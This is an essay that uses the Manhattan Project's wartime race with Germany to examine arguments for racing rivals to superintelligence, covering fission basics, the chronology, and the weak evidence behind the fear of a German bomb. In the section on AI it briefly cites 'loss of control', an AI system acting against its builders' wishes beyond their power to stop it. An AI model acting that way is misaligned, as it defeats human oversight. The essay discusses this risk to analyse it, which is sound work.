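# The Manhattan Project's race with Germany as a precedent for acting before rivals on superintelligence

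## What is the race argument, and what happened between 1939 and 1945?

The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs. It began out of fear of Germany. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms can split, and scientists in Britain and America, many of them refugees from Hitler, worried that Germany would be the first to turn the discovery into a weapon. President Franklin Roosevelt agreed to support research in October 1939 and approved full-scale production at the end of 1942. Germany did study nuclear fission during the war, in a programme known as the Uranverein, but this never became an industrial effort to make a bomb. The Allies found this out in stages from late 1943, but almost nobody stopped work. In August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered, the United States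 dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in Japan, which had no bomb and no prospect of one.

### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind the project has outlived it, and people now apply it to artificial intelligence. The race argument is the claim that one must build a dangerous technology now because a hostile rival may get it first. Its steps are these:

1. The weapon is feasible.
2. A hostile rival may build it first.
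3. A rival's monopoly on it would be intolerable.
4. Building it oneself prevents that monopoly.
5. So one should build it now.

*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Department of Energy's official history, reports that Roosevelt approved research for a very similar reason. He believed the United States could not risk Hitler alone having atomic bombs.

The word "may" in the second step is important. With Hitler as the rival, Roosevelt needed to see only a modest chance of a German bomb for the argument to hold. This makes the argument powerful. It also makes it hard to abandon, because evidence about a secret foreign programme seldom rules out the possibility completely.

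The race argument's weak point at first was feasibility. Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who later ran the first reactor, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. A British committee code-named MAUD changed minds in Washington in July 1941, when it reported that about ten kilograms of the right kind of uranium would make an enormous explosion. The report also made a German bomb more credible, since evidence that persuades a country it can build a weapon tends to persuade it that its rival can too. Gosling notes that Germans had discovered fission and, since the spring of 1940, had devoted much of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin to uranium research.

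The fourth step gives less protection than it seems to, because building a bomb does not stop an enemy from building one. It only ensures that the enemy will not be alone in having it, and the protection then comes from the threat of retaliation. A weapon built for that reason alone is meant to deter an enemy who has the same weapon from using it. If the enemy turns out not to have one, the weapon no longer serves that purpose, but it still exists.

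The argument also holds only if no safer means would work and building the weapon does not create a danger as bad as the one it averts. Other means did exist. Saboteurs blew up the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, a material for one type of reactor. The raid slowed the German work without ending it, according to *The Race for the Bomb* from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

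### Why a bomb needs factories

When a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones, a process called fission. The pieces weigh slightly less than the original, and the missing mass turns into energy. Fission also releases neutrons, usually two, which can split more nuclei and start a chain reaction. If each fission causes exactly one more, the uranium gives off steady heat, as in a reactor. If each causes two, the number of fissions doubles at every step, and about eighty doublings are enough to split all the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, this takes about a millionth of a second.

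Natural uranium cannot be used to make a bomb because more than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, which can. A reactor can still run on natural uranium if it surrounds the uranium with a material such as graphite that slows the neutrons down. Slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, so a large enough pile of graphite and natural uranium can barely sustain a reaction. But such a pile is far too big to be a bomb, and a reaction that depends on slow neutrons would blow the material apart before much of it had split. A bomb needs fast neutrons, so it needs kilograms of nearly pure explosive material. There were two ways to get it, both enormous undertakings.

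One was to separate uranium-235 from the rest. The two kinds of uranium are chemically identical and differ by only three neutrons, so separating them depends on a tiny difference in weight. In 1940 the available instrument was the mass spectrometer, which sends charged atoms through a magnetic field that bends the paths of the lighter ones more sharply. Gosling reports that a single one would have needed 27,000 years to produce one gram. Engineers responded by repeating the separation on a vast scale, for instance by pumping uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, each of which lets slightly more of the lighter kind through.

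The other way was to make plutonium, an element that Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley identified in 1941. Uranium-238 turns into plutonium after absorbing a neutron in a reactor. Plutonium splits even more readily than uranium-235, and because it is a different element from uranium, chemists can separate the two. But making it in quantity takes a powerful reactor. Henry Smyth's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), says that producing one gram a day requires 500 to 1,500 kilowatts. The designers had experience only with a pile that ran at 0.2 kilowatts, which would have needed roughly 7,000 to 20,000 years to make a kilogram. Smyth thought that in peacetime nobody "in his right mind" would try to scale up that much in one stage.

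A country can understand fission thoroughly, or even run a small reactor, and still be far from having a bomb. Wellerstein (2013) argues in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that Germany's lack of an industrial programme mattered much more than how well its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, understood chain reactions.

### From Berlin to Nagasaki

The dates below follow Gosling's chronology, except for the finding of November 1944, which comes from the museum's account.

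| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin. Lise Meitner, a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch explain the result. |
| August–October 1939 | Albert Einstein, with the émigré physicist Leo Szilard, writes to warn Roosevelt. Germany invades Poland. Roosevelt sets up a uranium committee, which makes its first outlay, $6,000, the following February. |
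| July 1941 | The MAUD report reaches Washington and promises a bomb in about two years. |
| 9 October 1941 | Roosevelt tells Vannevar Bush, his chief organiser of war research, to find out whether a bomb is possible and what it would cost, and to stop short of production. |
| December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor. Germany declares war on the United States. |
| January–September 1942 | Roosevelt gives Bush his approval, then assigns construction to the army. General Leslie Groves takes command. |
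| December 1942 | Fermi's team achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago. Roosevelt approves the production plants. |
| 1943 | Work begins on uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, and on bomb design at Los Alamos, New Mexico. |
| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit concludes that Germany has no bomb and is unlikely to get one soon. He is scientific head of the Alsos mission, the American team that follows the advancing armies to investigate German nuclear work. |
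| 7 May 1945 | Germany surrenders. |
| 16 July 1945 | Los Alamos tests a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert, a test with the code name Trinity. |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | A uranium bomb destroys Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb Nagasaki. Japan surrenders on 14 August. |

By the end of 1945 the project had cost $1.89 billion. According to Wellerstein, 63 per cent went to Oak Ridge, 21 per cent to Hanford and 4 per cent to Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked. One Oak Ridge plant, which pumped uranium gas through barriers, cost about seven times as much as Los Alamos. The whole project accounted for a little under one per cent of what the United States spent on the war.

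The workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but many more people took part because turnover was high at the big construction sites. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945. The estimate is rough because it assumes an average replacement rate of about 17 per cent a month and counts anyone hired twice as two people.

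Published totals for the project's cost vary with the closing date. Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* puts spending at $2.2 billion by the time of the Trinity test. Monthly accounts that Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, posted beneath Wellerstein's article on the workforce add up to about $1.7 billion by the end of July 1945 and reach $2.2 billion only at the end of 1946. They also show when the money was spent, and therefore how much remained unspent when doubts about the German threat began.

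### Three decisions

The United States made separate decisions to begin the bomb project, to keep going once the German threat had faded, and to drop the bomb, so whether it was right to build the bomb is more than one question. The three are referred to below as the starting, continuing and using decisions.

The decision to start took more than three years. In October 1939 Roosevelt agreed only to a committee. Two years later he still had not let Bush move to production, and he did not approve the plants until December 1942, by which time officials feared that the American effort was behind Germany's. Anyone who defends the decision to start has to say which of these steps they are defending, since a $6,000 grant needs much weaker evidence than building an industry does.

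The project continued by default, so the decision to go on cannot be dated. Gosling's chronology records no meeting at which the project's leaders asked whether to continue if Germany had dropped out. On Norris's figures, the project had spent about $361 million by the end of 1943, less than a fifth of its total to the end of 1945, and it spent another $939 million during 1944. Part of that money was no doubt already committed to half-built plants and signed contracts, so it is uncertain how much a halt would have saved. Still, most of the spending came after the first serious indications that the German programme was small.

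In the summer of 1945, the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and scientists that advised on the weapon, recommended using it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. On 21 June it rejected the Franck Report, a proposal from scientists in Chicago to demonstrate the bomb first. Germany was out of the war by then, and Japan's own atomic research had never had a high priority. The committee's reasons for using the bomb did not include a race with Japan.

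Each of these decisions rested on different facts at a different time, so a verdict on one does not carry over to the others. One can consistently think that the fear of 1939 justified starting the project and that no similar fear justified continuing it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, took roughly that position. Others defend the bombing of Japan on the ground that it brought an early surrender. Even if they are right, that would not vindicate the race argument, which was about Hitler. Horror at Hiroshima also does not show that the refugees were foolish to be afraid.

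Each decision helped cause the next. Starting the project led to the building of the plants, which made it easy to continue, and continuing gave a new president, Harry Truman, a finished weapon when the enemy was Japan rather than Germany. Anyone who starts such a project as a deterrent is also choosing, without knowing it, what later leaders will be able to do once that purpose has gone.

### Why the episode matters to arguments about AI

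Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. AGI might lead quickly to superintelligence if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Some analysts they survey think superintelligence could give its holder a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, for example by finding an enemy's missile submarines or building an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this and expects countermeasures to defeat such schemes. If he is wrong, a rival's monopoly on superintelligence would be at least as frightening as the one Roosevelt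 had in mind.

Supporters and opponents of a race to superintelligence both cite the Manhattan Project. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. On the other side, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) draws the lesson that mistaken estimates of a rival's progress push a project to take risks it would otherwise refuse, and AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* points to the nuclear arms race that followed the American success. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumption that motivates the race, that whoever gets there first will gain a decisive military advantage, is also what makes it so dangerous. Rendall and colleagues add a hazard with no counterpart in 1945, loss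 of control, in which an AI system acts against its builders' wishes and they cannot stop it. The hazard grows if a government gives such a system authority over its weapons or decisions because it fears a rival will do so first.

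## Why did the Allies believe they were racing Germany?

From 1939, the scientists who urged Britain and the United States to act argued that Germany might build an atomic bomb first. They had good evidence that German scientists understood fission and that the German government was taking an interest in uranium. But nobody in Britain or America had evidence that Germany was building the factories a bomb requires. The scientists inferred that it was, mostly from their own knowledge and what they would have done in Germany's place.

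### The attempt to keep fission secret

The discovery of fission was not a German secret. Horst Kant, a historian at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, notes that Hahn and Strassmann published it in the first 1939 issue of a German journal. Physicists everywhere then faced the same question of whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases the neutrons that a chain reaction needs.

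Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, and when he heard of fission in January 1939, he wanted to keep the Germans from learning whether it could produce one. According to his *Reminiscences*, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, the physicist Isidor Rabi took the request for secrecy to Fermi, his colleague at Columbia University in New York, who replied "Nuts!" Fermi explained that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if "we may die of it". Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it, which was also the reasoning behind the later case for a bomb project.

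Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and a colleague, Walter Zinn, found the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's group found them too. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the journal to hold them back while Szilard and his friends tried to persuade other laboratories to do the same. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what followed. Two leading British physicists and a laboratory in Washington promised support. But Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had already reported in print that fission releases neutrons, and it would not stop publishing. Joliot believed in open science. He and his colleagues also thought a bomb was many years away, and they expected to lose credit and funding if they kept quiet while others published. They found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep a pact that, as far as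 they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Columbia then published as well.

This attempt to stop a German bomb without building one failed because the laboratories could not rely on each other's silence. The results they published left a good basis for judging what German physicists knew. According to Weart, the facts published by March 1939 included that each fission releases two or three neutrons and that uranium-235 is the isotope that splits. Over the next year, teams in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union each worked out that a reactor was possible. It was therefore reasonable to assume that German physicists had the same basic ideas as American ones. It was less safe to assume they also knew that a reactor could make plutonium and that one could isolate enough uranium-235 for a bomb, because those discoveries came in the spring of 1940, when physicists outside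 Germany were starting to censor themselves.

### Einstein's letter and its two facts about Germany

In July 1939 Szilard and his friend Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian refugee, began to worry that Germany would buy up the uranium of the Belgian Congo. Szilard remembered that Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians, and the two drove to Long Island to find him. Their plan to warn Belgium became a letter to Roosevelt after Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, offered to deliver one by hand. Szilard sent Einstein a short draft and a long one, and Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August. Sachs delivered it on 11 October, according to *Leo Szilard*, a history page from the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI).

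In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) thought a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium almost certain in the near future, but a bomb only "conceivable – though much less certain". He thought a boat might carry such a bomb into a port, but that it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He asked Roosevelt to appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of ore and help find money for university laboratories. This was a much smaller request than a Manhattan Project, though *Are you really in a race?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the letter as a call for one.

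Einstein put his evidence about Germany in the last paragraph of his letter. He wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He suggested this might have to do with the fact that the son of von Weizsäcker, a senior German government official, worked at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin, where scientists were repeating some of the American work on uranium.

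The suspicion behind the letter was partly right. *The Nazi Atomic Bomb* (Preston, 2016), a student paper that draws on the standard histories, describes a meeting of officials and scientists in Berlin on 29 April 1939 that led to a ban on exports of uranium compounds. So physicists had reached the German government, and it had acted. But the ban was weak evidence of a bomb project. At about the same time Sir Henry Tizard, a British government adviser, recommended keeping uranium out of German hands, though Britain then had no bomb programme. Had Britain acted on his advice, a German physicist could have drawn the same alarming conclusion about Britain that Einstein hinted at about Germany.

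In 1939, it was reasonable to infer that Germany had the knowledge and some official interest. One could only guess whether it was building anything, and Einstein did not claim to know. His letter made a reasonable case for his requests, which were roughly to watch Germany, buy ore and pay for experiments.

### Frisch and Peierls: a bomb from a pound of uranium

The bomb Einstein described was too big to fly because physicists still imagined it as tons of natural uranium. Otto Frisch, who had helped explain fission, and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees at the University of Birmingham, changed that in March 1940 by asking what would happen if someone separated out the uranium-235 and used it nearly pure. Their paper started the British programme and was, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025), the first technical description of nuclear weapons to reach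 high officials on either side of the Atlantic.

Frisch and Peierls calculated how large a ball of uranium-235 must be to explode. Neutrons arise throughout the ball but escape through its surface, so a larger ball keeps a larger share of them. At the critical radius, the surplus of neutrons from fission balances the loss, and any larger ball explodes. Frisch and Peierls found that this radius is 0.8 times the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. That distance depends on how large a target each nucleus presents, which nobody had measured for fast neutrons in pure uranium-235. They assumed a value of 10⁻²³ square centimetres, which gave an average distance of 2.6 centimetres, a critical radius of 2.1 centimetres and a critical mass of 600 grams. They proposed a bomb of about one kilogram.

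Frisch and Peierls had overestimated the size of the target that a uranium-235 nucleus presents to a neutron. A 1994 note in *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, a reprint of their paper, calls this "a surprising slip" and puts the correct figure about three times smaller. The critical radius is inversely proportional to the target's area, and mass increases with the cube of the radius, so their estimate of the critical mass was about thirty times too small. With that correction, the critical mass would have been around 18 kilograms.

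By making a bomb look easy to build, this mistake also made a secret German bomb look plausible. They estimated that a plant of about 100,000 separating tubes would yield 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, enough for one bomb of the size they proposed every ten days. At the corrected critical mass, the same plant would have needed about six months to produce enough for a single critical mass. They also thought that a separation plant need not be big enough to attract attention. If that were so, finding no sign of a German plant would not show that Germany lacked one.

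Frisch and Peierls (1940) wrote in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that they had no information that anyone else had had the idea. They thought it "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing the weapon, since all the theoretical data were published, but also "quite possible" that nobody there had yet realised that separating uranium isotopes was the key. They listed what would help settle the matter: activity at the Czechoslovak mines, German purchases of uranium abroad, and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented what they took to be the best method of separation. They also wanted their own paper kept secret, in case a rumour of it gave a German scientist the idea.

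Frisch and Peierls argued that Britain should begin production as fast as possible, whatever such a search found and even if it never meant to attack with the bomb. If Germany had the bomb, no shelter would protect people on a large scale, and the most effective reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Separating the uranium would take at least several months, so it would be too late to start once Germany was known to have a weapon. They doubted that Britain should use the bomb to attack, because it would probably kill a great many civilians, which they thought might rule it out.

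The argument for building a bomb purely as a deterrent is coherent. It depends on the delay between learning of a German bomb and being able to answer it. The longer a bomb takes to build, the stronger the reason not to wait for proof. But the same delay applies to the enemy, and if a bomb takes years and a huge industry, there is more time to notice the enemy building one. Frisch and Peierls thought it would take months and a plant nobody would notice.

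### The MAUD report and the slow American start

The British government set up the MAUD Committee that spring to examine the idea. The committee reported in July 1941 that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but now thought a bomb feasible (MAUD Committee, 1941). The bomb would contain some 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 and do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. A plant costing about £5 million could produce a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month, and the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943.

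The committee's only evidence about Germany was that the Germans had taken great trouble to obtain heavy water. It did not think this pointed to a bomb, because it had concluded that heavy water was useful only for processes unlikely to be "of immediate war value". It added that the Germans might have realised this too, and that its own line of work would occur to "any capable physicist". This was a fair claim about what the Germans could think of, but the evidence of what they were doing suggested a reactor, and the committee set it aside in favour of what it would have done itself.

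By then the bomb's purpose had also widened. Frisch and Peierls had wanted it as a counter-threat to a German bomb. The MAUD Committee expected it to bring "decisive results in the war" and judged that its cost compared well with that of ordinary bombing. The committee added that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended first, since no country would want to be without such a weapon. This reason still applied after the Allies learned that Germany had no bomb.

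The Americans had meanwhile done little, more because they had doubts about the bomb than because they were confident about Germany. When Szilard asked the navy for money in July 1939, an adviser replied that it had almost no way to support such research. Roosevelt's uranium committee first met that October. Smyth reports that it recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for a reactor experiment. In his 1960 account, *America 1938 through November 1940*, Szilard recalled that the early money was far less than was needed. Most American work was on producing energy.

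In the spring of 1941 Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess the research, and Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, led the panel. Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* listed first among the military uses the scattering of radioactive material over enemy territory, which he thought might be the quickest to apply. According to Gosling, the report did not persuade Bush that uranium would be useful if war came soon. A second Academy report also disappointed him. Days later, according to OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, he received a draft of the British findings.

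Those findings changed minds because they estimated how much material a bomb would need, what it would cost and when it could be ready. James Conant, Bush's deputy, had wanted to shelve the uranium work until after the war. In September 1941, as quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014), he told the work's advocates, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first." That sentence does not mention Germany. Once Conant believed the bomb was possible, he assumed somebody would make it.

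On 9 October 1941, before the United States entered the war, Bush took the British report to Roosevelt, with Vice-President Henry Wallace present. Roosevelt told him to push the research as fast as possible and confined policy to himself, Wallace, Bush, Conant, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff. He said he could find the money, and he wanted to approach the British "at the top", OSTI reports. Two days later he wrote to Churchill to propose that they coordinate. Roosevelt did not approve production, but the official historians Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson treat this meeting as the fundamental decision to proceed, according to Cameron Reed, a physicist who has studied the project's records.

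Compton's panel then looked specifically at a bomb. In its report of 6 November 1941 (National Academy of Sciences, 1941), the panel said that a bomb would need 2 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235 and that bombs might be available in quantity in three or four years. It urged haste on grounds of national defence. Germany appears in the body of the report as a target, and the panel estimated that one to ten tons of uranium-235 could destroy its military and industrial sites.

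### Compton's German bombs of 1943

Nobody was finding out what Germany was doing. On 9 March 1942, Bush told Roosevelt that the work was under way at full speed and that the United States might be in a race, but added, "I have no indication of the status of the enemy program" (Bush, 1942, *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*). He had taken no definite steps to find out.

Three months later Compton ran the Chicago laboratory working to produce plutonium. On 22 June he wrote to Bush that the German threat was even closer than they had supposed. "If the Germans know what we know", he argued, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". American plans called for a bomb a year after that.

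Compton had no access to intelligence on German work, and in the same memo he asked for more effort to gather it. He had assumed that the Germans were as able as the Americans and knew as much, and he most likely got his date by giving the American timetable an earlier start. This is mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival knows, wants and does what you would in its place. Each part of that assumption needs its own evidence. Compton had good grounds for his view of what the Germans knew, and it was reasonable to suppose that Hitler would want such a weapon if someone offered it to him. But Compton was guessing about what Germany was doing, and he was wrong. The Germans saw much the same possibilities but judged the job too big for a country already stretched by war, and at about this time they decided not to give it priority. They mirror-imaged too, since they thought it very unlikely that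 the Americans would succeed either.

The fear was also useful to Compton, who wanted the project to move faster and whose own laboratory was part of it. He seems to have been sincere, and other leading scientists, including Conant, Harold Urey and Ernest Lawrence, warned that the Germans were clever and the Americans had started slowly. But the scientists best able to judge how soon Germany might have a bomb would also receive the money if the answer was "soon", and Bush had no separate estimate to compare with theirs. By Reed's account, Roosevelt had approved an $85 million plan a few days before the memo, so Compton was pressing for speed, not for the project's first large sum.

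### What the rising estimates implied

While the scientists worried about Germany, their estimates of what a bomb would take kept growing. In December 1942 the Military Policy Committee, which Bush chaired, asked for the money to build full-scale plants. Its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) put the total cost at about $400 million.

| Estimate | Uranium-235 for a bomb | Cost | When |
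|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | About 1 kg | "Certainly not prohibitive" | Several months to separate the uranium, at best |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | About 11 kg | £5 million for a separation plant | First material by the end of 1943 |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | 2 to 100 kg | $50–100 million for a separation plant, plus about $30 million | Three or four years |
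| Military Policy Committee, December 1942 | 25 kg | About $400 million for the whole programme | A good chance by mid-1945 |

The MAUD Committee estimated that a plant producing a kilogram a day would cost £5 million, or about $20 million. Seventeen months later the Americans expected a plant of the same kind and output to cost $150 million. Such increases were bad news for the American project, but they also suggested that Germany would struggle, since it would face the same obstacles with less industry to spare and while being bombed.

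The committee partly recognized this. Judging by its own difficulties, it thought it "highly improbable" that Germany could use a bomb in 1943, the year Compton had named. Like Compton, it was reasoning about Germany from the American case, but its reasoning was sounder because physical obstacles are the same in every country, while governments' priorities differ. The evidence on heavy water had become more worrying, since Germany had taken over the Norwegian plant and increased its output, and scientists now knew that a heavy-water reactor could produce plutonium. But the committee's belief that Germany might be six months or a year ahead rested on little more than the fact that Germany had started in 1939. The committee admitted that it had almost no real information and that such comparisons were "nearly pure speculation".

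The report treated the obstacles only as delays to a German bomb and never seriously considered that they might have discouraged Germany from trying to build one. It even welcomed new obstacles, on the ground that American energy would win if the race was long enough. The report also gave a reason to continue besides Germany. Even if the war was likely to end before a bomb was ready, the United States had to be among the nations with atomic power, especially if a super-explosive came with it. Roosevelt approved the plants that month. Groves did not appoint his own intelligence group to find out what the Germans were doing until late 1943.

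## How close was Germany to a bomb?

Germany was never close to having an atomic bomb during the war. Its scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction, never separated a useful quantity of uranium-235 and never had any plutonium to study. In 1942, while the United States committed to building factories, the German army considered the same weapon and gave up control of the research. Most historians accept this but disagree about why the Germans did so little, and some of the explanations flatter the scientists.

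### A small reactor programme

The German uranium project began in April 1939 as a civilian research group. Shortly before the war, Army Ordnance, the office that developed the army's weapons, took it over and put the physicist Kurt Diebner in charge. In September, Army Ordnance called the leading scientists together and asked Heisenberg to work out how to use the energy in uranium. He reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium if heavy water or very pure carbon slowed the neutrons. An explosive would need almost pure uranium-235, and he thought producing it would take an enormous industrial effort. The project therefore concentrated on a reactor.

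The German uranium project stayed small. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, count fewer than a hundred people in 22 institutes and 12 cities, nearly all of them university and institute staff who kept their normal salaries. The project spent about 10 million marks during the whole war, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, while the Allies spent more than 400 times as much. The table adds figures from Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, a paper in the repository of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT).

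| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People | Fewer than 100 | 125,310 at the peak |
| Money | About $4 million | $1.89 billion by the end of 1945 |
| Uranium metal | About 13.7 tonnes in the whole war | 100 tonnes in one pilot reactor at Oak Ridge |
| Heavy water in the largest reactor to use it | About 1.4 tonnes, no chain reaction | 6.3 tonnes, running from May 1944 |
| Uranium-235 | Laboratory experiments only | Enough for one bomb by August 1945 |
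| Plutonium | None | Enough for a bomb every ten days or so by the end of 1945 |

Army Ordnance chose heavy water over graphite in 1940. Walther Bothe in Heidelberg had found that the purest graphite he could get absorbed so many neutrons that a graphite reactor seemed either impossible or enormous. Because Fermi's graphite reactor worked, later writers long assumed that Bothe had made a mistake. Popp and colleagues think he measured correctly and that German graphite, made from coal, had more impurities than American graphite, made from oil. Three years earlier, Popp and de Klerk had called the army's decision unconvincing, partly because a larger graphite pile should have worked even with the absorption Bothe measured. The decision made the project depend on a single plant in Norway, which at first produced only 10 kilograms of heavy water a month.

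The 22 reactor experiments tested arrangements too small to sustain a chain reaction. The scientists put a neutron source inside a stack of uranium and heavy water and counted the neutrons that came out. If more came out than the source supplied, fission was multiplying them. In the spring of 1942 Heisenberg and Robert Döpel in Leipzig measured an increase of one per cent, with about 570 kilograms of uranium and 140 kilograms of heavy water. They wrote that simply enlarging the arrangement would yield a working reactor. Fermi's group reached the same stage at about the same time, but by December it had 350 tonnes of graphite and achieved a chain reaction. The German groups kept dividing small deliveries of material among themselves, and Diebner and Heisenberg ran rival experiments without combining their supplies.

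The last attempt took place in March 1945 at Haigerloch in south-west Germany, where Heisenberg's team had moved to escape the bombing of Berlin. They hung uranium cubes in heavy water, a design that Diebner's group had developed, and surrounded them with graphite to reflect neutrons back. According to the South African Military History Society, they used 1.5 tonnes each of uranium and heavy water. Even with all the heavy water poured in, there was no chain reaction. The apparatus had no control rods, and Popp and de Klerk think a chain reaction would have killed the experimenters.

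A chain reaction at Haigerloch would still have left Germany very far from a bomb. A reactor makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, and the Nagasaki bomb used about six kilograms. Wigner feared that Germany might build a 100-megawatt reactor and have six bombs by the end of 1942. Such a reactor would make enough plutonium for one bomb in 80 days. But the first American heavy-water reactor, which was much larger than the Haigerloch experiment, ran at 0.3 megawatts and would have taken over 70 years to make that much.

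### The decisions of 1942

In December 1941 the German advance in Russia was failing, and the army had to concentrate on weapons that would be ready within about nine months. Nobody could promise a uranium bomb that soon. Army Ordnance returned the project to the civilian Reich Research Council in early 1942.

It did so although its own staff had described the bomb in a report that February. According to *New light on Hitler's bomb* (Karlsch and Walker, 2005), they wrote that pure uranium-235 would be a million times more powerful than ordinary explosives, that a reactor could make plutonium, which would be about as powerful, and that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive. The American panel had estimated 2 to 100 kilograms three months earlier. But Popp and colleagues point out that the promises about plutonium come in the introduction and conclusion. The technical chapters,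 which draw on some 140 secret reports, contain no work on plutonium and leave out the splitting of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, on which a bomb depends.

In June 1942 Heisenberg spoke to Albert Speer, the new armaments minister, and an audience of military and industrial leaders. His text, which turned up decades later in Russian archives, mentions a nuclear explosive once, where he said it did "not appear impossible" that one could be made some day, after a reactor was running. Speer offered to build cyclotrons at least as large as the American ones. Seaborg's group had used one of these particle accelerators to make the first plutonium. Heisenberg declined the offer, citing a lack of experience. The scientists said that with the resources they had, a bomb would take at least three to five years, according to the introduction to *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among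 German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* in the online archive German History in Documents and Images. Speer concluded that there would be no bomb in this war, and reactor research continued on a modest scale.

Three to five years is close to what the American panel had told Bush. The two governments had similar estimates of the material and time needed, though Germany's were based on far less work. They made opposite decisions. The United States could put men and money into a bomb that might be ready in 1945. Germany needed weapons within months, and it would have had to build the factories under air attack.

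The Germans also doubted that anyone else would finish in time. Heisenberg did tell Speer's audience that "many of the best laboratories" in America were working on the problem and that it might prove decisive if the war with America lasted several years. But Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the official's son whom Einstein had mentioned to Roosevelt, said in August 1945 that "we were all convinced that the thing could not be completed during this war". Most such statements about expectations date from after the war, when the speakers had reasons to defend themselves, so the lack of hurry in the German work is better evidence that their doubts were real.

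Heisenberg gave his talk in the same month of 1942 that Compton warned Bush that German bombs might fall in 1943. Heisenberg and Compton each mentioned the other side's scientists as a reason to keep working. Roosevelt had just approved a large crash programme, but Speer started no bomb programme, and neither side knew what the other had decided.

### Whether Germany could have done it

Germany could pay for a huge weapons project when its leaders wanted one. The V-2 rocket programme cost about 2 billion marks and used some 60,000 concentration camp inmates and other forced labourers, a third of whom died. Popp and colleagues ask whether an effort on that scale could have produced a bomb by 1944, in time to affect the war.

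They rule out a uranium bomb for Germany. Oak Ridge cost about $1.2 billion, and by the end of the war it was using almost one per cent of American electricity, when the American supply was about three times as large as Germany's. A plant that size would also have been an easy target for bombers. Plutonium was cheaper. Hanford cost about $390 million, roughly half of what Germany spent on the V-2. They conclude that Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944 if it had begun a determined effort by about the middle of 1940, although they think success very unlikely even then. Germany would have needed much more heavy water and uranium, and probably reactors and chemical plants in caves. It would also have needed a cyclotron to study plutonium, and the one Bothe was building in Heidelberg was not running until 1944.

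In the summer of 1940 Germany had just defeated France and saw no need for an atomic bomb. On this reckoning, Germany had already lost its chance to build one in time for the war when Compton wrote his memo. This judgement relies on hindsight, and the scenario behind it is deliberately the most favourable one imaginable. But the scenario does show that a German bomb was not physically absurd when the Allies began to worry about it.

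### What Germany knew of the Allied project

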